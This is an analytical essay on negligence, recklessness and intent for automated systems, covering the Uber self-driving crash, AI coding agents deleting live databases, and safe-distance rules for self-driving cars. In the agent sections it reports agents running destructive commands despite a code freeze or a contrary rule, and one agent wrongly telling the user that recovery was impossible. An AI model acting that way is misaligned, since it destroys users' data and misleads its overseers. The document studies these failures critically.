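For most of the approach, the car did not register a risk, because its software had measured where Herzberg was but repeatedly predicted that she would not be in the way. Its risk-taking was mindless, like that of the woman who knew her dog was in the van but never drew the obvious conclusion. There is also no sign that the software gave Herzberg's safety less weight than a punctual arrival, because it had no prediction of harm to her to weigh.

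This description fits the last 1.2 seconds less well. By then the software had identified an imminent collision and still held back the brakes, which someone could call willful. The software was applying a fixed rule for every emergency of this kind, though, and did not weigh the danger to Herzberg against the inconvenience of a false alarm. If anyone knowingly accepted a risk, it was the engineers, who had made that comparison months earlier when they wrote the rule, without any particular pedestrian in mind.

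### Decisions that people made knowingly

Uber's engineers added the delay because they worried about false alarms, which could make a test car brake violently for no reason. The risk was real, since a car behind might run into the test car. But that risk would have been as much a reason for a shorter delay, or for an immediate warning to the operator, as for a full second with no warning.

Uber also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These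 figures are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research also found, in a closed-course test, that an ordinary Volvo of the same model would avoid a dummy or slow down a lot before hitting it. Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing that December, which shows that the precaution was available, though not that it was careless to go without it earlier.

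Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record how the software behaved. Uber's third decision was to give both jobs to one person, who entered the records on a tablet. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators.

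In each case people knew that they were removing or limiting a safeguard. It is harder to say whether they knew that the remaining risk was unreasonable, which recklessness would require. They had some warning, since Uber's checks of in-car video between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, nine of whom it dismissed. But Uber made these checks infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber also admitted, according to Streetsblog USA, that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be, which sounds more like negligence.

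Many European legal systems have a category between mindless and willful risk-taking. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, describe "conscious negligence" as thinking of a possible harm, unreasonably refusing to take it seriously, and going ahead. This may best describe managers who knew that their operators sometimes looked at phones but trusted that nothing would go wrong.

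Under the Hand formula, each of Uber's decisions could look reasonable to people who assumed that the other safeguards worked. A braking delay is unlikely to cause harm if an alert operator is ready to brake, and one operator may seem enough if the car can brake for itself. Together, though, the decisions left Herzberg's life dependent on one person's attention. Uber's self-driving group needed to assess the combined risk, but it had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

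Its accident record was also a poor guide to P. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. This record mostly reflects how the cars performed while operators were there to correct them. Uber needed to know how likely the software was to fail while the operator was looking away.

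### The causes the Board named

The NTSB distinguishes the probable cause of a crash from factors that contributed to it. It named four parties.

| Party | What the Board named | Role in the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Failing to monitor the road and the driving software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip | Probable cause |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against their complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture | Contributing |
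| The pedestrian | Crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Further factor |
| Arizona Department of Transportation | Insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing | Further factor |

The driving software is not on the list. The Board treated its failures as expected limitations of an experimental system, and held that Uber should have managed them with additional safeguards.

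Complacency, in the technical sense used here, means that people tend to monitor an automated system less carefully the more reliable it is, and so miss the rare occasions when it fails. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and said Uber's managers had become complacent too, since they dropped the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

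### Who answered for it in law

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). The Yavapai County Attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*) and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

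Giannini and Kwik list "the problem of many hands" among the features of AI that make criminal negligence difficult to apply, and Uber's test programme is a good example. Different people may have chosen the braking delay, switched off Volvo's system and cut the number of operators. A prosecutor would have to show that one of them, or the company as a whole, had fallen far enough below reasonable care to deserve punishment. This was much easier to show for the driver, who had been filmed looking down at her phone.

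Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The original felony charge carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. Under the plea deal, her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) reports that she also had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies.

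By pleading guilty to endangerment instead of negligent homicide, Vasquez received a lighter punishment but admitted to a more culpable state of mind. In Arizona, negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, whereas endangerment requires recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Endangerment is the lesser crime because it does not require a death. Since the two sides negotiated the plea, it is weak evidence of what she was thinking.

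Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019), so no jury divided responsibility among the parties by percentage. The company paid compensation, and only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

### What a human supervisor owes

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position an operator like Vasquez can end up in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even though she had limited control over what it did, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

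Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to Vasquez and calls her a "liability sponge". He argues that people who passively watch a reliable system lose their ability to notice anomalies and look for stimulation elsewhere. On this view, a law that requires constant vigilance would in effect require something they cannot do, so they would breach it just by taking the job.

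The obvious reply is that Vasquez was negligent in an ordinary way. According to phone records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, the last time for five seconds, and she looked up about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its data show that she was not using it. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reports that the police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

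The Hand formula supports this reply. The burden of leaving a phone in a bag is close to zero, and Uber's rules already required it. The operator began streaming before the car reached a public road, rather than drifting into distraction after a long shift, so she can be blamed for a choice she made while fully able to see what was wrong with it. She took the risk to Herzberg mindlessly, because she did not see Herzberg until the end, but she must have known that she was not watching the road.

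This reply succeeds against Vasquez but does not help Uber much. The NTSB described her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and a company that relies on people to supervise machines has to plan for how people typically behave. Uber had caught other operators with phones and had a camera pointed at every driver's seat, so checking the video more often would have taken little effort. Reasonable care required Uber to guard against negligence like hers.

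The idea of a moral crumple zone fits a more careful operator better than it fits Vasquez. Suppose an operator with no phone has watched an uneventful road for two hours, and her attention lapses for three seconds just as a pedestrian steps out. Uber allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. The software would not alert her when it detected the emergency, but only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. A prosecutor might still point out that she was at the wheel and could have braked, but few people could do much better in her place.

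Negligence law should excuse this operator, because it requires only the care a reasonable person would take. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that no theory of negligence makes a person liable for harm that she could not have prevented by taking more care. If AI systems regularly put their users in that position, because the errors are unforeseeable or people cannot keep up with the machine, then injured people will regularly lose their claims against those users. Unlike Elish, who worries that the human supervisor gets too much of the blame, Selbst worries that the victim may go without compensation when the supervisor deserves none.

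Selbst is mainly interested in tools that advise people, such as medical software that recommends a treatment. He regards the AI in self-driving cars as a special case that humans can oversee reliably, because a driver can see a pedestrian in the road, whereas a doctor may be unable to tell a brilliant recommendation from a mistaken one. The Tempe crash supports his view that a person is able to see the danger, but it gives less reason to think that a person will keep watching for it.

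He also resists the usual answer of holding the manufacturer liable for a defective product because, he argues, professionals could then escape their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". This objection is weaker for a test operator, who did not choose the system and could not change it. Uber both developed and deployed the system, so shifting responsibility from her to the company would place it on the party that had designed the software and her working conditions.

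Htin proposes applying the Hand formula to the deployer as well as to the operator. B then includes the cost of making supervision possible, for example by giving the operator active tasks, training her for the system's failures, and showing her when it is uncertain. If a company skips these steps to save money and someone gets hurt, he thinks the breach will be "mathematically evident". That is too optimistic, because someone still has to estimate how many accidents each measure would prevent. Uber adopted measures of this kind after the crash. It put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

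Giannini and Kwik also reject permanent human oversight as a "crude fix" that risks scapegoating the operator and often cancels the benefits of automation. They recommend training and licensing users, and want regulators to require tests of whether people can take control when a system hands it over. Uber could have run such a test on a closed course, with its motorised dummies and an operator who had been in the car for an hour.

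## Software agents that recognise a risk and act anyway

The software in the Uber car did not predict that Herzberg would enter its path until it was too late to stop. Coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a user's systems, raise a different problem. Some have taken actions that their instructions plainly ruled out.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. His project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the running system. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted his live database. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

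Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its answers online. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes several of them. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had run database commands without permission, despite the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". It also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion with a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself.

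The agent's conduct fell short of any reasonable standard. A careful engineer who had been told to change nothing would have asked before running a command that could delete data, since asking takes almost no effort. Blame is a matter for the people involved. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without touching the code. These changes suggest that the freeze had been only a written instruction to the model, with no technical barrier to enforce it. If so, Replit was relying on the agent to follow instructions, much as Uber relied on its operator to pay attention.

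A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, with one call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Some rental firms then could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect a car. According to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database*, the agent had been doing a routine task, and a rule forbade it to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. The company got its data back two days later.

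Crane blamed "systemic failures" as well as the agent. Tom's Hardware points out that Railway's interface wiped the backups once the main database was gone. The backups therefore offered little protection against a command to delete the database, whether it came from an agent or a person.

### What an agent's own account is worth

If we took the two agents at their word, we would put them in different categories. Replit's agent described breaking an instruction, which sounds willful. Cursor's agent wrote "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it", which sounds mindless. But it also wrote "I guessed instead of verifying", which implies it had noticed there was something to verify.

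Neither account is good evidence of what the agent registered when it acted. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing likely text to follow the conversation so far. The conversation usually contains the agent's instructions and the commands it ran, so the model can often describe correctly what it did. But its explanation of why it did so may not match the calculations that produced the command. People often say they "panicked" when they explain a blunder, and a model that has learned from their writing could use the word whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

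Lemkin's leading questions make the agent's answers even weaker evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and repeated most of the question as a list of admissions. Someone also asked it to rate the disaster out of 100, and it answered 95. A lawyer who questioned a human witness this way would learn more about the witness's willingness to agree than about the accident.

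The agent's answer about the rollback was wrong, and it is one of the few that outsiders could check. The Stack quotes Replit's guide, which described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. The guide referred to the "development environment", so there may have been real doubt about whether the feature covered a live database, but the agent stated as fact something it had not established. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

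Records made before the deletion would be more useful. Long conversations sometimes exceed what a model can take in, and Replit's logs could show whether the freeze instruction was still in the text the model received at that moment. Many agents also write out some reasoning before they act. If an agent wrote "this may be the live database" and then deleted it, that would be much stronger evidence than a later apology, but it would not be conclusive. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, notes that it is often unclear whether such reasoning contributes to a model's decision or is just a by-product.

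Investigators can also restore the agent to its state just before the deletion and run it many times, with and without the freeze instruction. If it deletes the database in 40 of 100 runs with the instruction and in 90 of 100 without it, the instruction influenced the choice but did not reliably prevent the deletion. If the rate is the same either way, the instruction probably played no part, even though the agent could recite it later.

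### Two estimates of the same risk

The Hand formula can separate mindless from willful risk-taking if we apply it twice with different probabilities. An act is negligent if the agent skipped a precaution whose burden B was less than P × L on a *reasonable* estimate of P. The negligence is also willful if B was less than P × L on the agent's *own* estimate, because the agent had itself estimated a risk high enough to justify the precaution.

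*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a paper on the mathematics of causation, illustrates the same distinction with a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea that the treatment was dangerous for such patients, perhaps we should not blame him. But a court may care less about what he knew than about what he should have known.

Suppose a coding agent is about to clear a database that it believes is a test copy. Asking the user first would cost $50 in lost time and would certainly prevent a mistake. Clearing a live database would cost $100,000. Asking is therefore worth it whenever the chance that the database is live exceeds 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. The table shows what happens if the agent goes ahead without asking.

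| Reasonable P | Agent's own P | Expected loss, reasonable P | Expected loss, own P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | $1,000 | $10 | Negligent and mindless |
| 1% | 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Negligent and willful |
| 0.01% | 1% | $10 | $1,000 | Not negligent, although the agent ignored its own warning |

The agent in the first row recognised a danger but underestimated it so much that asking did not seem worth $50. The agent in the second row estimated the risk correctly but disregarded its estimate. The agent in the third row overestimated the risk and went ahead anyway. The actual risk was reasonable, so a civil court would find no breach, but the developer should worry about a system that overrides its own warnings.

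These figures only illustrate the test, and legal recklessness requires more than the second row does. Under the Model Penal Code, the risk must also be *substantial*, and disregarding it must be a gross lapse. If an agent's own estimate were 0.06 percent, the expected loss would be $60 against a burden of $50, so the agent would count as willful under the test. A court would be unlikely to consider a 1 in 1,700 chance of losing some data substantial, or a $10 misjudgement gross.

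A fixed cut-off for P would be simpler, but it would ignore how serious the harm would be. Ashton points out that a 0.5 percent chance of breaking a window is not the same as a 0.5 percent chance of killing someone. He thinks this makes recklessness harder for a programmer to prevent than intentional harm, because the programmer has to supply an outside standard, which may change, and rank how bad each outcome would be. A court's job is easier, because it needs to prove less about what the system believed.

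It can be hard to decide what estimate of a risk would be reasonable for a machine. People share a great deal of common sense, so a jury has a good idea of what an ordinary driver would notice. Ashton observes that algorithms vary widely in design and aren't guaranteed to have any particular knowledge. He considers asking what the best current systems could have known, which would require experts. When an agent deletes a database, it can be compared more simply with human administrators, who do the same job and know to check which database they are connected to.

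What an agent should have known also depends on how easily it could have found out. Perrier turns this idea into a formula for companies. It scores a company's access to a fact by how quickly and how reliably its systems can establish it:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + T / τ)

T is the expected time to find the fact, and τ is a reference time suited to the context. If an automatic check could tell whether a database is live in two seconds with a 5 percent error rate, and τ is one minute, the score would be about 0.92. If the law set the threshold at 0.9, it would treat the company as knowing the fact, even if nobody had looked it up. If the same fact were somewhere in a month's worth of paper archives, the score would be close to zero.

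Perrier suggests that skipping a fast query that uses few resources could help to show willful blindness. Skipping it is clearer evidence of carelessness, because an agent that "guessed instead of verifying" may never have suspected anything. A court or legislator would also have to choose the formula's threshold, which is its most important number.

Relying on the agent's own estimate of risk raises a further difficulty, because a system could benefit from being wrong. Ashton warns that an algorithm might learn a picture of the world that suits its own objectives. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks quickly might come to underestimate the danger of deleting things, because low estimates let it finish sooner. It would resemble Clifford's shipowner, except that it would have acquired the convenient belief through training instead of persuading itself. Under the two-estimate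 test, such an agent would count as mindless. That accurately describes the agent at the moment it acts, but its developer chose the rewards and may have had reason to expect the result.

### From risk to intent

A delete command that works will remove the data, so the risk is that the database is live and somebody needs it. An agent that was almost sure it was deleting live records would have gone beyond recklessness to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge.

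Ashton offers formal definitions for these higher levels, and bases them on criminal law so that courts might accept them. An algorithm *directly* intends a result if four conditions hold:

1. It could have chosen a different action.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action could foreseeably cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or by its own estimate had an alternative that was less likely to cause it.

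An agent also intends any step necessary to achieve something it intends. If it deletes a database to clear an error, and the error cannot be cleared any other way, it intends the deletion too.

An algorithm *obliquely* intends a side effect if, by its own estimate, the side effect is almost certain to follow either from its action or from achieving its aim. Ashton's example is a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect insurance. The passengers will probably survive because the bomb will probably fail, but if his plan works they will almost certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths. Similarly, a low chance of success would not excuse an agent that runs a clean-up script it expects to fail, knowing that customers' records will be lost if the script succeeds.

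Under a third definition, an algorithm has *ulterior* intent if it is already committed to an action that it would carry out with intent if some foreseeable situation arose. This fits software that no longer learns after release, because its future choices are in a sense already settled. Ashton acknowledges that, oddly, releasing such a system could then count as an attempted crime before the system has done anything.

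The last condition for direct intent is too broad. The agent in the first row of the table put the chance of harm at 0.01 percent and did not ask. It could have asked, it could understand the loss, it estimated that the loss was possible, and asking would have made the loss less likely. Read literally, the definition implies that the agent directly intended to destroy the customer's data. It would also imply that everyone who drives intends to crash, since staying at home is safer.

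Ashton defends the condition with the case of someone who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. We infer that the shooter intended harm without needing a confession. The example is persuasive because the harm is so likely and the shooter has no good reason to fire, but the condition requires neither. Ashton accepts that a system following this rule would have to balance it against its task, or a very safe car might never leave the garage. The Hand formula provides such a balance, but it separates reasonable from unreasonable risks and cannot by itself show what an agent intended.

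He does not formally define recklessness or negligence in his paper, but he argues that distinguishing recklessness from the higher levels requires two models of the world, the algorithm's own and one that outsiders accept as accurate. The two-estimate test applies that requirement to a single number.

### Inferring fault from design and from logs

Courts may never be able to determine clearly what a particular agent estimated. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine three observable features instead. How the system pursues goals stands in for intent, how it makes predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. Investigators would then place these findings in a causal diagram that links the system to its developer, the firms that adapted it, its deployer and its user.

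Mukherjee and Chang describe their scheme as a legal fiction that lets a court trace a machine's actions to the human choices behind them. Its purpose is to identify human fault, and they do not want to give machines legal personality. They compare it with Roman law, under which slaves could trade but could not be sued. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it. If the slave had merely been managing a fund the master had entrusted to him, the master was liable only up to the fund's value.

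In their main example, a user asks a system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the developer can answer that it built a general-purpose tool. The more independently the machine acts, the harder it is to hold the people around it liable. Ashton worries about the same gap in liability, but he asks what the machine intended and treats the answer as possible evidence about its owner.

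The safety features are the most promising part of the proposal. Investigators could determine from the design why Replit's agent was able to write to a live database during a freeze, and why one command could erase both PocketOS's data and its backups. They would not need to know what either agent had registered.

The stand-in for foresight, a system's general ability to predict harm, needs more caution. It shows what the system could have foreseen on a particular occasion, but not what it did foresee, so it is good evidence of negligence and weaker evidence of willfulness. The woman who left her dog in the van could predict what heat does to dogs, but that does not show that she foresaw the harm when she left it there.

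*AUDITA* (2026) proposes auditing groups of machine agents by examining logs of their messages, certified as authentic, rather than the agents' design. An auditor first lists each party's obligations at the time, such as a required review or the authority to stop an operation. The auditor then looks for messages, or missing messages, that breached those obligations, judging them against both the system's written specification and what a reasonable agent would have done. The code freeze would be one such obligation, and the delete command would breach it. If a party was careless but its carelessness made no difference to the outcome, the auditor reports that it breached its duty without causing the harm, which is how negligence law would treat it. The proposal leaves the division of liability to the courts.

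### Knowing, spotting and acting

The fullest evidence on the gap between what agents can recognise and what they do comes from an experiment on language models reported in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 144 test cases from a collection called ToolEmu, in which an agent uses software tools and the dangers include lost money and breaches of privacy. A language model simulated the tools' responses, so no real system was at risk. The researchers ran several agents on these cases and obtained 934 records of what the agents did. They used a language model to pick out the risky records, removed near-duplicates, and filtered the rest by hand, which left 328.

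They turned each record into three tests.

- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short summary and says whether the action is risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
- **Identification.** The model reads the full record, including the user's request, the agent's commands and the tools' responses, and says whether it is risky.
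- **Execution.** The model takes over as the agent just before the risky action and decides what to do next. Another language model scores the result from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning completely safe, counts as a pass.

| Test | Lowest and highest pass rate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Above 98% for every model | Above 98% |
| Identification | 60.3% to 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Execution | 4.8% to 25.6% | 13.3% |

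All three tests used the same 328 scenarios, so we can calculate the minimum overlap between spotting a danger and failing to act safely. On average, models spotted the danger in the record in 78.2 percent of scenarios and acted safely themselves in 13.3 percent. Even if they spotted the danger in every scenario they handled safely, they must on average have spotted it but not acted safely in at least 64.9 percent of scenarios.

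The tests do not establish that this is willful risk-taking on a large scale, although it looks like it, because identification and execution were tested separately. In the identification test, asking whether a record was risky told the model what to look for. In the execution test, nobody asked that question and the model was busy with the user's task, so it may have had the knowledge without using it, like the woman who forgot her dog. The identification test also concerned an action that some agent had already taken, whereas in the execution test the model could choose a different action and create a different danger.

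Tang and colleagues repeated the execution test, this time giving the agents safety guidelines along with their task. They also tried a second safeguard, in which a separate copy of the same model checks each proposed action and sends it back if it seems risky. Before the check, the model rewrites the detailed record as a short general description, because models recognise risks more easily in that form. The table shows the pass rates for four of the eight models.

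| Model | Task only | With safety guidelines | With the separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |

Across all eight, the average pass rate rose from 14 percent to 45 percent with the guidelines, and to 69 percent with the check. An agent that acts safely after a reminder may have overlooked the danger before, or the reminder may have led it to put safety ahead of finishing the task. Similarly, an employee who starts to wear a helmet after a manager's warning might have forgotten about it before, or might not have bothered.

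A better test would be to copy an agent just before it acts, ask one copy to estimate the danger, and let the other continue, so that the question does not affect its behaviour. This would not prove that the acting copy had used the estimate, but the estimate and the behaviour would be measured much closer together than when a model is asked about a finished record. The test would also help to decide which estimate to use in the two-estimate test, since a model may give different answers about a summary and the full record.

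The size of the gap also depends on how the test was designed. The researchers chose these 328 scenarios because agents had already behaved riskily in them, so an average pass rate of 13.3 percent does not mean that agents act unsafely in most ordinary work. Every scenario was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 percent on knowledge and identification. Only the top score counted as a pass, so an agent that took a small risk failed along with one that wiped a disk.

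Better models did not clearly have smaller gaps between identification and execution. Tang and colleagues compared each model's gap with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of −0.06, which is practically none. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems at length before answering, had about the same gap as other models of similar ability. With so few models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate trend. The models date from mid-2023 to early 2025, so the pass rates may no longer hold for current agents. The PocketOS deletion involved a 2026 model, but one accident cannot show how often such accidents happen.

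For companies, the success of the separate check matters more than whether the agent was aware of the risk. The check used the same model that had made the mistake, so the burden of running it was an extra call to a system the deployer already had. Useful actions that the checker wrongly blocks add to the burden, and could add a lot if it is too cautious. But a company that knows its agents often fail to act on risks they can recognise, and still lets them run destructive commands without any check, is in a worse position than the agent, because the company is aware of the risk whether or not the agent was.

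### Reasonable care in advice

An informal experiment in 2026 tested for a similar gap in the advice of newer models. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 five everyday scenarios in which a user describes a plan and asks for an opinion. Each scenario had two versions: in one, the user just asked what the model thought, and in the other, the user wanted to be guided only by the law of negligence. Each model answered each version 100 times, and the answers were scored from 1 (advises against the plan) to 5 (approves it).

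Mentioning negligence law lowered the average score by 0.58 points. The biggest change came when a user planned to throw bags of broken glass into a dumpster. Claude Opus 4.6 normally approved, with an average score of 4, and overlooked the people who collect the rubbish. When the user mentioned negligence, it identified the danger to them and its score fell to 1, so it already had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it.

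A score can be too low. In another scenario, a high school football player wants to throw a ball to a young fan in the stands. The author thought there was too little information to say whether the player would be liable for an injury, and scored the plan 4, but Gemini's average fell from 2.8 to 1 when the player mentioned negligence. Grok's score was too high in a scenario where a user with no apparent experience planned to nail new shingles over a friend's leaking roof. The author considered this a clear case for liability, but Grok still gave it 3.8 under the negligence prompt.

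The law also permits some conduct that most people would dislike. In one scenario, lightning has hit a neighbour's tree, which is now leaning towards his house, and the user is afraid to go outside. The law generally imposes no duty to rescue, so the user may stay indoors without even warning the neighbour. The models approved of staying indoors slightly less when the user asked only about negligence. The author suggests that the models may have treated the question as a sign of selfishness and nudged the user towards helping.

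The experiment is too small to show how careful these models are in general. One person wrote the scenarios and decided on the correct answers, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, helped score the repeated runs. The experiment had no third version that mentioned, say, safety or good manners, so any hint of caution might have had the same effect as the reference to negligence. Most importantly, the models only gave advice, and a model that warns a user about broken glass might still delete a database without asking when it acts as an agent with access to a company's servers.

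## Due care written as a formula: safe distance for self-driving cars

The law describes reasonable care in words, and courts usually decide what it required after an accident. A self-driving car has to decide many times a second how close it may get to the car in front, so its engineers need a numerical rule in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked at Mobileye, an Intel company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines what a car must do to avoid being responsible for a crash.

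The designers of RSS present it as an interpretation of the duty of care, but in negligence law it concerns breach, because it defines which conduct falls below the required care. They wanted a rule that engineers could mathematically prove safe without first collecting crash statistics from billions of miles of driving.

RSS does not promise to keep a car out of every accident. A car in the middle lane of a crowded highway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot stop them from hitting it. It could avoid that risk only by staying parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the same limit. The aim of RSS is therefore that the car never causes an accident, and that it can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

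1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, if there is room to stop.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule requires a car to keep enough distance to stop in time even if the car in front brakes hard. That distance depends on six quantities.

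| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the leading car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time, before the following car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a | The most that the following car might accelerate during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b₁ | The least that the following car will brake after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| b₂ | The hardest braking to allow for from the leading car | 8 m/s² |

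The minimum distance d is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance that the following car covers before it starts to brake. The worst case is that it was speeding up when the leading car braked, so the formula lets it accelerate throughout the response time. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed that it has then reached. The last term is the leading car's own braking distance, which counts in the follower's favour because the leading car also moves forward while it stops.

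In the example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. The following car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking, and the leading car covers 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore about 43 metres, or just over two seconds of driving at that speed.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the two speeds as they were.

| Changed assumption | Minimum distance |
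|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The following car will brake at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4 | 24 m |
| The response time is 1 second, instead of 0.5 | 63 m |
| The leading car might brake at 10 m/s², instead of 8 | 48 m |
| The leading car might stop instantly | 68 m |

A car 30 metres behind another would be too close under the original assumptions, but far enough back if it were sure to brake at 6 m/s². A less capable car must therefore keep a greater distance, so a developer cannot lower the standard by fitting weak brakes.

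### Proper response and fault

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the cars are closer than the minimum distance. Being in one is not yet a fault, since another driver may have created it. Fault depends on the "proper response", which for a car following another has three parts:

1. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate by more than a.
2. After that, it must brake by at least b₁ until the distance is safe again.
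3. If it has come to a stop and the distance is still unsafe, it must not set off.

The leading car also has an obligation, which is not to brake harder than b₂.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds properly will never hit the one in front, as long as the leading car stays within its braking limit and does not reverse. When the gap first shrinks to the minimum, the following car has just enough room to stop in the worst case. Every dangerous period therefore ends without a crash, because either the gap becomes safe again or the following car stops. It may set off again only when the gap is safe, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of this result for cars one behind the other.

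In traffic, the car works out its proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front.

Changing lanes makes fault harder to assign. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS also defines a minimum sideways distance. Who must respond depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. Suppose car B is 10 metres ahead of car A in the next lane, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. They are too close lengthways, but this is not dangerous while they stay in their lanes. If B drifts across in front of A, the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe, so B must stop moving sideways. If B keeps going and A hits it from behind,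 B is responsible. If both cars had been in the same lane and A had closed the gap, A would have been responsible.

In the first case, once B has failed to respond properly, the fifth rule still requires A to brake or swerve if it can avoid the crash that way without endangering anyone else. If A could have done so and did not, it is responsible too.

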